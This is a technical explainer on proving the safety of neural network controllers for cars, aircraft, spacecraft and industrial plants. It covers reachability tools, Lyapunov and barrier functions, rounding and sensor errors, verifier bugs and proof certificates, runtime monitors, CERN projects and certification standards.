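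The third case study is a simulated Zeppelin that must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its controller flew for 30,000 steps without a crash. N3V then took 4.1 hours to find potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input region. The simulation drew the turbulence uniformly at random, so the sequences of gusts that cause a crash almost never occurred in testing.

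VerSAILLE requires that someone has already proved an envelope safe. Such a proof is realistic for well-studied problems such as braking and collision avoidance, but less so for a new kind of robot.

### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis works without an envelope. The verifier bounds the command over a set of starting states, encloses every state the system could reach by the next decision, and repeats this with the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

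Errors can accumulate quickly even in a small system, such as $x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac12 u_t$ with the controller $u = -x$. Each step halves $x$, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that uses only intervals computes that $u$ is between −1 and 1, so it bounds the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. This is the dependency problem again, since the intervals don't record that $u$ is always $-x$. The computed interval grows by half at every step and reaches ±57.7 after ten.

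Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but the error still grows by half at every step. If the verifier follows a piece of half-width $r$, its interval after ten steps has half-width $57.7r$ and is centred near zero. The verifier therefore needs about 580 pieces to show that the system ends within 0.1 of zero. With four such variables, it would need about $10^{11}$.

It helps more to record how the command depends on the state. If the verifier bounds the command by linear functions of $x$, it obtains $u = -x$ exactly in this example, and the next state is $x/2$. For a real network some error remains. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\delta$, and the dynamics multiply existing errors by at most $\lambda$. The total error after $k$ steps is then at most

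$$\delta\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{k-1}).$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1. With $\lambda = 1.1$, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps. In practice $\delta$ also grows, because the bounds on the network get looser as the set gets larger.

### Results from ARCH-COMP

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the category's latest results. All the tools ran on the same hardware, but the organisers don't rank them.

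The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with products of the shared unknowns. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physics. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, and it splits the starting set into pieces and runs many of them in parallel. CORA first simulates random runs to look for violations. If it finds one, it repeats that run with guaranteed bounds, because the violation could be a rounding error.

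CORA settled 21 of its 23 problems, with 14 proofs and seven violations. These are some of its results:

| Problem | State variables | Time span | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved | 3.2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved | 5.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated | 6.8 s |
| CartPole (smaller start) | 4 | 10 s | proved | 227 s |
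| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | 95 s |

The number of state variables does not determine how hard a problem is to verify. The quadrotor has 12, and CORA proved that from any starting state in a box 0.8 wide in six of them, it reaches its target altitude and stays there. But CORA couldn't settle the docking problem, which has only four state variables.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it. The starting set is large, with each position coordinate between 70 and 106. It also leaves hardly any margin below the speed limit. At the corner nearest the target, the limit is 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so even a small error in the first few steps could make the proof fail.

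The CartPole proof covers only 2.6% of the volume of the benchmark's starting set, because CORA reduced the range of each variable to 40% of the specified width.

The previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), had the same 12 benchmarks. CORA proved, refuted and failed to settle the same problems that year, mostly in similar times, so the set of problems it can settle has not grown. The docking problem also ended in "unknown" in 2025, after 100 seconds.

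### Taylor polynomials with automatic splitting

A verifier can reduce the error per step by describing the reachable states with higher-degree polynomials. Evans and Armellin (2026) do this for spacecraft in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. They insert the network into the equations of motion and solve these numerically, but replace every number in the calculation with a polynomial in the deviation from a chosen starting state. A single calculation then approximates the final state for all nearby starting states.

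Two flights to the same target can take different times, so the final state at a fixed time is not always the most useful result. Evans and Armellin therefore compute the state at an event, such as the closest approach to the target. They express the time of the event as a polynomial in the starting state, then substitute this into the polynomial for the trajectory. Bounding the result over a box of starting states gives, for example, a range for the closest distance.

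A polynomial of degree $n$ is accurate only near the state it is expanded around. On a box that extends a distance $r$ from that state, the error is at most $Cr^{n+1}$ for some constant $C$. Halving $r$ divides this bound by $2^{n+1}$, provided that $C$ doesn't grow. For degree 5, the factor is 64, compared with 4 for a linear approximation. The method estimates the error on each box and splits any box where the error is too large. It needs fewer splits where the motion is nearly linear.

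The main drawback is the number of terms. A polynomial of degree 5 has 126 terms in four variables and 6,188 in 12. The method also requires a smooth controller, such as a tanh network. The final bounds account for the terms that the polynomials leave out, but not for the small errors that the numerical solver makes at each time step, which a strict proof would also have to bound.

Evans and Armellin apply the method to two controllers, one that steers a spacecraft to a nearby target in orbit and one that guides a transfer from Earth to Mars.

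### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to every state, much like an energy. It is zero at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else. If $g(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ under the neural controller, the main condition is

$$V(g(x)) \;\le\; (1 - \kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The value of $V$ then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, so the system approaches the resting state.

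For the system that halves $x$ at every step, $V(x) = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function because $V(x/2) = V(x)/4$. Since $V$ never increases, a system that starts between −1 and 1 stays there forever. Interval-based reachability couldn't prove this for even one step without splitting the starting set.

The condition usually holds only in part of the state space, so Li and colleagues restrict it to states where $V(x)$ is below some level $\rho$. Such a region is rarely a box. They therefore choose a box $\mathcal{B}$ and have the verifier check that every state in it satisfies

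$$\big(V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)V(x) \;\text{ and }\; g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\big) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) \ge \rho.$$

If a state in the box has $V(x) < \rho$, the next state is also in the box and has a lower value of $V$, so the same argument applies to it. From any such state, the system therefore stays in the box and converges to the resting state. The region formed by these states must also exclude all unsafe states, which the verifier can check separately.

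The check uses the branch and bound procedure described earlier, with the controller, the dynamics and $V$ combined into one function. At the resting state both sides of the inequality are zero, which leaves no margin, so Li and colleagues add a small tolerance. In their example $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the tolerance is $10^{-6}$. When $V$ is below about $10^{-5}$, the tolerance can outweigh the decrease, so the check proves only that $V$ eventually falls to about that level, which is close enough to rest for most devices.

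For continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which $V$ changes, $\nabla V(x) \cdot \dot{x} \le -\kappa V(x)$. The verifier therefore has to bound the gradient of $V$, so Li and colleagues add the gradient calculation to the function being verified. They also check that the system can't leave through the sides of the box.

A disturbance such as wind can be modeled as an additional input. Suppose the disturbance can raise $V$ by at most $\nu$ in one step, so that $V(x_{t+1}) \le (1 - \kappa)V(x_t) + \nu$. A system that starts with $V \le \rho$ then keeps $V \le \rho$ if $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, because $(1 - \kappa)\rho + \nu$ is at most $\rho$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the level $\rho$ must be at least 0.1. Each disturbance variable adds a dimension to the box, so the verifier may have to split it into many more pieces.

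### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ only has to keep the system out of unsafe states, not bring it to rest. It is at least zero on a safe set and negative outside it. The condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \dot{x} \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x)$$

for some $\alpha > 0$, wherever $h(x) \ge 0$. The system may approach the boundary of the safe set, but only more and more slowly, and on the boundary itself $h$ cannot fall any further.

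The invariant of the braking car provides a barrier function, $h = 2BD - v^2$. Its rate of change is $-2v(B + a)$, so the condition becomes

$$a \;\le\; -B + \frac{\alpha\,(2BD - v^2)}{2v}.$$

With $B = 5$, $\alpha = 2$ and a speed of 20 m/s, this allows an acceleration of at most 0 m/s² at 50 m and −5 m/s² at 40 m, the same limits as the envelope.

Li and colleagues give two versions of the check. The first includes the network's command in the formula and proves that this network keeps the system safe. The second, for a control barrier function, checks only whether some available command satisfies the condition in each state. If the dynamics are linear in the command, it is enough to try the extreme commands. This second version doesn't prove anything about a particular network, but it can prove that the allowed range of commands is never empty, which a controller with a clipping layer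 requires.

Researchers must first find $V$ or $h$. For complicated systems, they often train a second network to represent the function, and the verifier then has to bound both networks together. If the check fails, the system may still be safe, because a different function might work. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reported in 2024 that comparable proofs for unlimited time had not gone beyond networks of 30 neurons. Li and colleagues argue that their verifier scales much further, but their worked examples have only one or two state variables.

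### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Retraining the controller, where possible, can make any of these proofs easier. One common approach is to search for states that violate the condition, add them to the training data and train again. The cruise controller in the VerSAILLE experiments was retrained in much the same way. But this only corrects the network at the states found. It doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds, so a network may satisfy the condition everywhere and still be slow to verify.

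Certified training uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Suppose the condition is $F(x) > 0$. The region is divided into boxes, and for each box $i$ the verifier computes a lower bound $\underline{F}_i$ on $F$. The training loss is the average of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-\underline{F}_i),$$

which is zero for every box with a nonnegative bound. CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary matrix operations, so gradient steps can adjust the weights to raise them. If a box still fails, the program splits it and continues training on the two halves. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

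One ARCH-COMP benchmark shows a larger effect. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The benchmark includes two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on small sets of states instead of single states. In 2026, CORA proved the required property for both, but the first took 412 seconds and repeated splitting, while the second took 2.3 seconds. The training method thus changed the verification time by a factor of about 180, far more than CORA's times differed between 2025 and 2026. This is only one pair of networks, so the usual gain could be much smaller.

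The grid-cell networks of Tian and colleagues achieve a similar effect through the design of the network instead of its training.

### What each method assumes about the dynamics

All three methods prove safety for a model of the physical system, but their assumptions about the timing of decisions differ, and this can change the result.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | Time covered | Timing of decisions |
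|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (VerSAILLE) | A proved envelope | Unlimited | At least once every $T$ seconds |
| Reachability (ARCH-COMP) | A starting set | A fixed span | Usually at fixed intervals |
| Lyapunov function, discrete time | A function $V$ | Unlimited | At fixed steps |
| Barrier function, continuous time | A function $h$ | Unlimited | Continuous |

The barrier condition for the braking car assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously. At 60 m and 20 m/s, with $\alpha = 2$, it allows an acceleration of 5 m/s². If the controller then holds this command for half a second, the car needs a total of 61.25 m to stop, which is more than the 60 m available. The envelope accounts for this delay and limits acceleration in this state to about 4.5 m/s².

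One ARCH-COMP tool, immrax, treats every controller as if it reacted continuously, while the other tools model each command as held until the next decision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this led to different results on two of the 12 benchmarks.

A model in discrete time can miss an unsafe state between two decisions. The discrete version of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks also approximates the state's path during each step as a straight line. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s² for half a second, this causes a position error of about 0.6 m.

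The methods also differ in how much they assume about the surroundings. VerSAILLE's cruise control proof assumes that the car ahead never changes its speed, so it doesn't cover braking. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the car ahead does brake, but always with the same command. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, the pilot can respond to most advice with several different accelerations, but each of CORA's proofs assumes one fixed way of choosing among them. CORA proves the aircraft safe for two of the four starting climb rates if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

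## What a proof about the network leaves unproved about the device

Suppose a verifier has proved that a car's controller never commands an acceleration above −3 m/s² in the braking region. The verifier analysed a file of weights and treated the network as an exact function of real numbers, but the car runs a compiled program that rounds its results. That program reads speed and distance from imperfect sensors and sends its command to brakes that don't follow it exactly. The proof could also be wrong because of a bug in the verifier, or correct but about the wrong property.

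### Rounding on the device

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. Suppose the last layer of a controller adds four terms:

$$-2048 - 1 + 2048 - 2.5 = -3.5.$$

The exact sum satisfies the limit of −3 with a margin of 0.5. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the numbers just beyond 2048 are 2 apart, so −2049 can't be represented and the first step rounds to −2048. Adding 2048 gives 0, and the final command is −2.5, which breaks the limit. If the program adds −2048 and 2048 first, it computes the sum without rounding error and the command is −3.5.

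*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives similar examples for more precise formats. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0, but in double precision it is 1. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once.

Many verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up, but this accounts only for rounding errors in their own calculation, not the device's. If a verifier adds −2048 and 2048 first, every step is exact, so its interval contains only −3.5 and misses the −2.5 that the device gets by adding in a different order. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds the output on the device. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the device always adds in one fixed order and the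 verifier uses the same order and precision, but there is no such guarantee for other orders.

They also tested eight verifiers on image classifiers that they had deliberately made sensitive to precision or to the order of additions. Every verifier wrongly certified some of them. One classifier labelled 98% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled them one by one.

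An ordinary controller is unlikely to contain large terms that cancel like this, so rounding will usually change its command very little. The result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier or when the margin is close to zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding made two verifiers unsound.

Fixed-point arithmetic makes the device's errors easier to bound. It stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step, such as $2^{-10}$. Additions are exact unless the result is too large to store, so their order doesn't matter. Rounding after a multiplication causes an error of at most one step. If the total error in the command is at most 0.1, proving that the exact network's command is at most −3.1 guarantees that the device's command is at most −3.

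### Safe control with rounding, sensor and actuator errors

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend this idea to the whole closed loop. They build on VerSAILLE, which checks a network against a controller envelope, and also account for errors in sensing, computation and actuation, each up to a stated maximum.

Some envelopes become unsafe with any error. Suppose a robot at distance $p$ from a wall chooses a speed $v$ towards it and keeps that speed for at most time $T$. With exact arithmetic, the envelope $v \ge 0$, $Tv \le p$ is safe. But when the robot touches the wall, the only allowed speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because further errors could push the robot forward at every later decision. If the robot can reverse, it can choose a speed with $T(v + \delta) \le p$, where $\delta$ is the largest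 possible error in the speed.

Teuber and colleagues call an envelope robust if the controller can always keep the system safe under any errors within their limits. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses commands and the other chooses errors. A robust envelope guarantees only that a suitable command exists, so a separate proof must show that the network outputs such a command. The verifier does this by treating each error as an additional input with its own interval.

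In the robot example, $T = 1$ and the controller is

$$v = M - \frac{100}{p + 10}.$$

With $M = 10$, the speed at the wall is exactly zero, which leaves no room for error. With $M = 9.5$, the robot backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5. The paper proves this version safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed, but the margin is very small. At the wall, the sensor may read 0.25, which gives a speed of −0.256, and an error of 0.25 in the speed then raises it to −0.006.

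A tool called Daisy then generates a fixed-point program whose error stays within the proven limit. For the robot, a 32-bit program had a worst-case error of about 0.000005, far smaller than necessary. A program with at most 17 bits per number was accurate enough and took 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

The continuous cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE paper was not robust, because it relies on the car braking at exactly full strength. The envelope for the braking car has the same weakness. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, it allows only full braking at 5 m/s². If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s², the car needs 40.8 m to stop and hits the obstacle. One remedy is to assume weaker brakes than the car has. Teuber and colleagues revised their envelope and proved the new version safe and robust.

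| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Generating the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

The paper concludes that including errors adds no significant overhead. However, verifying the continuous cruise controller took 4.6 times as long, probably because the revised envelope makes the property more complicated. Even so, all four proofs took less than half an hour.

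For the continuous cruise controller, the proof allows an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. Daisy needed 31 or 32 bits per number to guarantee that the error stays within that limit. That is a lot of precision for such a loose limit, so Daisy probably overestimates the error. The program with mixed 31-bit and 32-bit numbers was no faster than one that used 32 bits throughout.

The guarantee still depends on software outside the proof. Daisy can't process loops, so the researchers write out every step of the network before running Daisy and restore the loops afterwards. A mistake in this conversion, or in the compiler that produces the hardware design, could change the controller's commands. One could instead verify the rounded network directly, but that problem is PSPACE-hard, and existing tools for it don't support the polynomial conditions in these envelopes.

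### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In the 2023 neural network verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so the results were hard to dispute. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) plant violations that standard searches miss. They train the network to misclassify an input chosen in advance, but to correctly classify the inputs that standard attacks find. They also include problems without planted violations, because otherwise developers would know that every answer should be "falsified". The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

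Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. Its designers know whether each formula is satisfiable, so they know the correct answer for each of the 100 problems. Half of the problems have no violation, so the benchmark also tests for the opposite error, reporting a violation where none exists.

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench. On SAT ReLU, SuperSimple had 14 penalties and CORA had one. The results don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, so the totals aren't counts of unsound proofs.

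Another verifier, nnenum, received 58 penalties across the main benchmarks, 54 of them on a language task. N3V, the tool behind the cruise-control and aircraft proofs, uses nnenum internally. The penalties are a good reason to check those proofs independently, though they don't show that the proofs are wrong.

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, had no penalties in the main benchmarks. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they wrote it mainly by instructing a language model. Avoiding penalties on thousands of problems is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the program is sound.

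Rounding also makes it harder to decide which tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property within a small tolerance, so the judges could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the specified region, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that proved the property.

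### Proof certificates

A verifier can write out a certificate that a much simpler program checks. Suppose it has proved that the network computing $\max(x, y)$ stays below 1.2 on the unit square by branching on its one ambiguous neuron. The certificate lists two cases:

- If the neuron is on, the output is $y$. Since $y \le 1$, the output can't exceed 1.2.
- If the neuron is off, the output is $x$. Since $x \le 1$, the output can't exceed 1.2.

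The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square and that each one rules out a violation. In a larger network, a case may involve thousands of linear inequalities. The certificate then gives a nonnegative multiplier for each inequality, and multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results produces an impossible statement such as $0 \ge 1$. Such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no common solution. Finding them requires solving a linear program, but the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions.

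As long as the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can produce a certificate that fails the check, but not a false proof that passes it. The drawback is that the certificate grows with the search, which can have thousands of cases. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates from all competitors as a longer-term goal. A certificate still covers only the exact network, so one has to bound the device's rounding errors separately.

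### Wrong properties and input ranges

A correct proof is of little use if the property contains a mistake. Suppose an engineer swaps the limits of the distance and asks about all states with $20 \le d \le 0$. No such state exists, so the verifier correctly reports no violation. Two quick tests would reveal the error. The first checks that a state that should be in the region satisfies the input conditions, and the second checks that the verifier rejects an output limit that is obviously too strict. For example, if the brakes can't exceed 8 m/s², the verifier should refute the claim that the command is always below −9.

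The file format can cause mistakes too. Competition files describe a violation instead of the requirement, so an engineer who wants the command to be at most −3 has to write that it is greater than −3. The first version of the format, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax, and each tool's developers wrote their own parser, which accepted slightly different files from the others. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with shared parsing software.

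The device may also supply inputs in a different form from the one used in the proof. Suppose a car's network takes speed in m/s, the proof covers 10 to 30 m/s, and the sensor reports km/h. When the car is moving at 20 m/s, the network receives 72, which is outside the proven range. At 20 km/h it receives 20, which is inside the range. The proof then applies to the network's command, but that command is meant for a car going 3.6 times as fast.

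### Inaccurate models of the physical system

Trajectory proofs also depend on the model of the system. A proof that assumes a car brakes at 5 m/s² remains valid for dry roads but doesn't cover a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s². On the wet road, stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m instead of 40 m, so a car that starts braking 40 m from an obstacle hits it at 8.9 m/s.

Delays can have the same effect. The envelope for this car assumes a decision at least every 0.5 s and allows the car to coast at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 50 m away. If the next decision comes after 0.6 s, the car has 38 m left and needs 40 m to stop.

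An engineer can allow for such differences by replacing exact values with intervals, for example braking between 4 and 5 m/s² and a delay of up to 0.6 s. The proof then covers every combination of values in those intervals, but the controller has to brake earlier even on dry roads. Very wide intervals may leave no useful commands.

### Monitoring the assumptions while the device runs

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. For the braking car, it could check before each command that the state lies in the verified region, that the last decision was recent enough, and that the new command satisfies the envelope. It could also compare the car's motion with the model's prediction. If the controller commands braking at 5 m/s² for half a second from 20 m/s, the car's speed should fall to 17.5 m/s. A measured speed of 18 m/s would mean the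 brakes delivered only 4 m/s².

However, the warning may come too late. If the car started braking 40 m from the obstacle, it now has 30.5 m left and needs 40.5 m to stop. Gentle braking beforehand might not have revealed the problem, because a slippery road may limit only strong braking. The envelope therefore still needs a safety margin for conditions that the monitor can't test in advance. The monitor also relies on its sensors, and if it uses the same faulty distance reading as the controller, both may treat a dangerous state as safe.

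ModelPlex, which derives VerSAILLE's test for a network's commands, was originally a method for building such monitors. VeriPhy combines a monitor with a fallback controller that takes over when a command fails the test. If the monitor, the fallback and the model are correct, the system is safe whatever the network does. Teuber and colleagues see this as a complement to their method when the network can't be verified directly. Verifying the network can still improve performance, because a network proven to stay within the envelope doesn't trigger the fallback as long as the assumptions hold.

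### Neural controllers at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is exploring neural networks for its accelerators and the industrial equipment around them. Fink, Adiego and colleagues distinguish three uses in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025). A network can model how a process behaves, choose commands in a closed loop, or estimate a quantity from sensor data. CERN's projects include steering particle beams, regulating a cooling tower and correcting the readings of radiation monitors.

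The cooling-tower network imitates model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem at each decision and can include safety limits as constraints. The network only approximates the method's results, so it can break a limit that the method enforces.

To verify such a network, engineers first have to state the requirements precisely. Fink and colleagues give two examples that concern the system over time: its temperature should stabilise around 30 °C, and it must never exceed 60 °C. The first is a functional requirement, which one could prove with a Lyapunov function. The second is a safety requirement, for which one could use reachability analysis or a barrier function.

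Some requirements concern only the network. In the cooling-tower project, the engineers wanted to know whether the controller could command a fan speed within a given range. Verifiers normally prove statements about all inputs, so the query is whether every input leads to a speed outside that range. A counterexample is then the desired result, because it is an input for which the network commands a speed within the range.

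The review describes a process in which a safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete condition on the system, and a formal methods expert writes it in a form that a tool accepts. They often have to repeat these steps because they use different terms and each tool supports only some kinds of property. CERN would eventually like tools that safety and control engineers can use directly.

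Fink and colleagues also considered general model checkers, which can analyse the code that runs on the device and find errors introduced when engineers translate the network into that code. But in their experience, these tools can't handle large networks because there are too many possible states and floating-point calculations take a lot of computation to analyse. For now, engineers can verify the network with specialised tools, but this doesn't verify the program that the equipment runs.

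### Standards and certification

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, currently doesn't consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. So an operator who follows it would probably let a network regulate the cooling tower's fans but leave an emergency shutdown at 60 °C to conventional equipment, so that safety doesn't depend on the network alone.

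Newer documents do address machine learning. Fink and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469, and say that these recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. CERN has not yet applied them to its neural network projects.

In 2023, the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report on using formal methods to assure machine learning. The verification competition includes a Collins network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems in that benchmark, so verifying a network of this size is no longer the main obstacle. But this network only makes estimates for maintenance. A flight controller would also need evidence about the aircraft's motion, its sensors and its onboard software.
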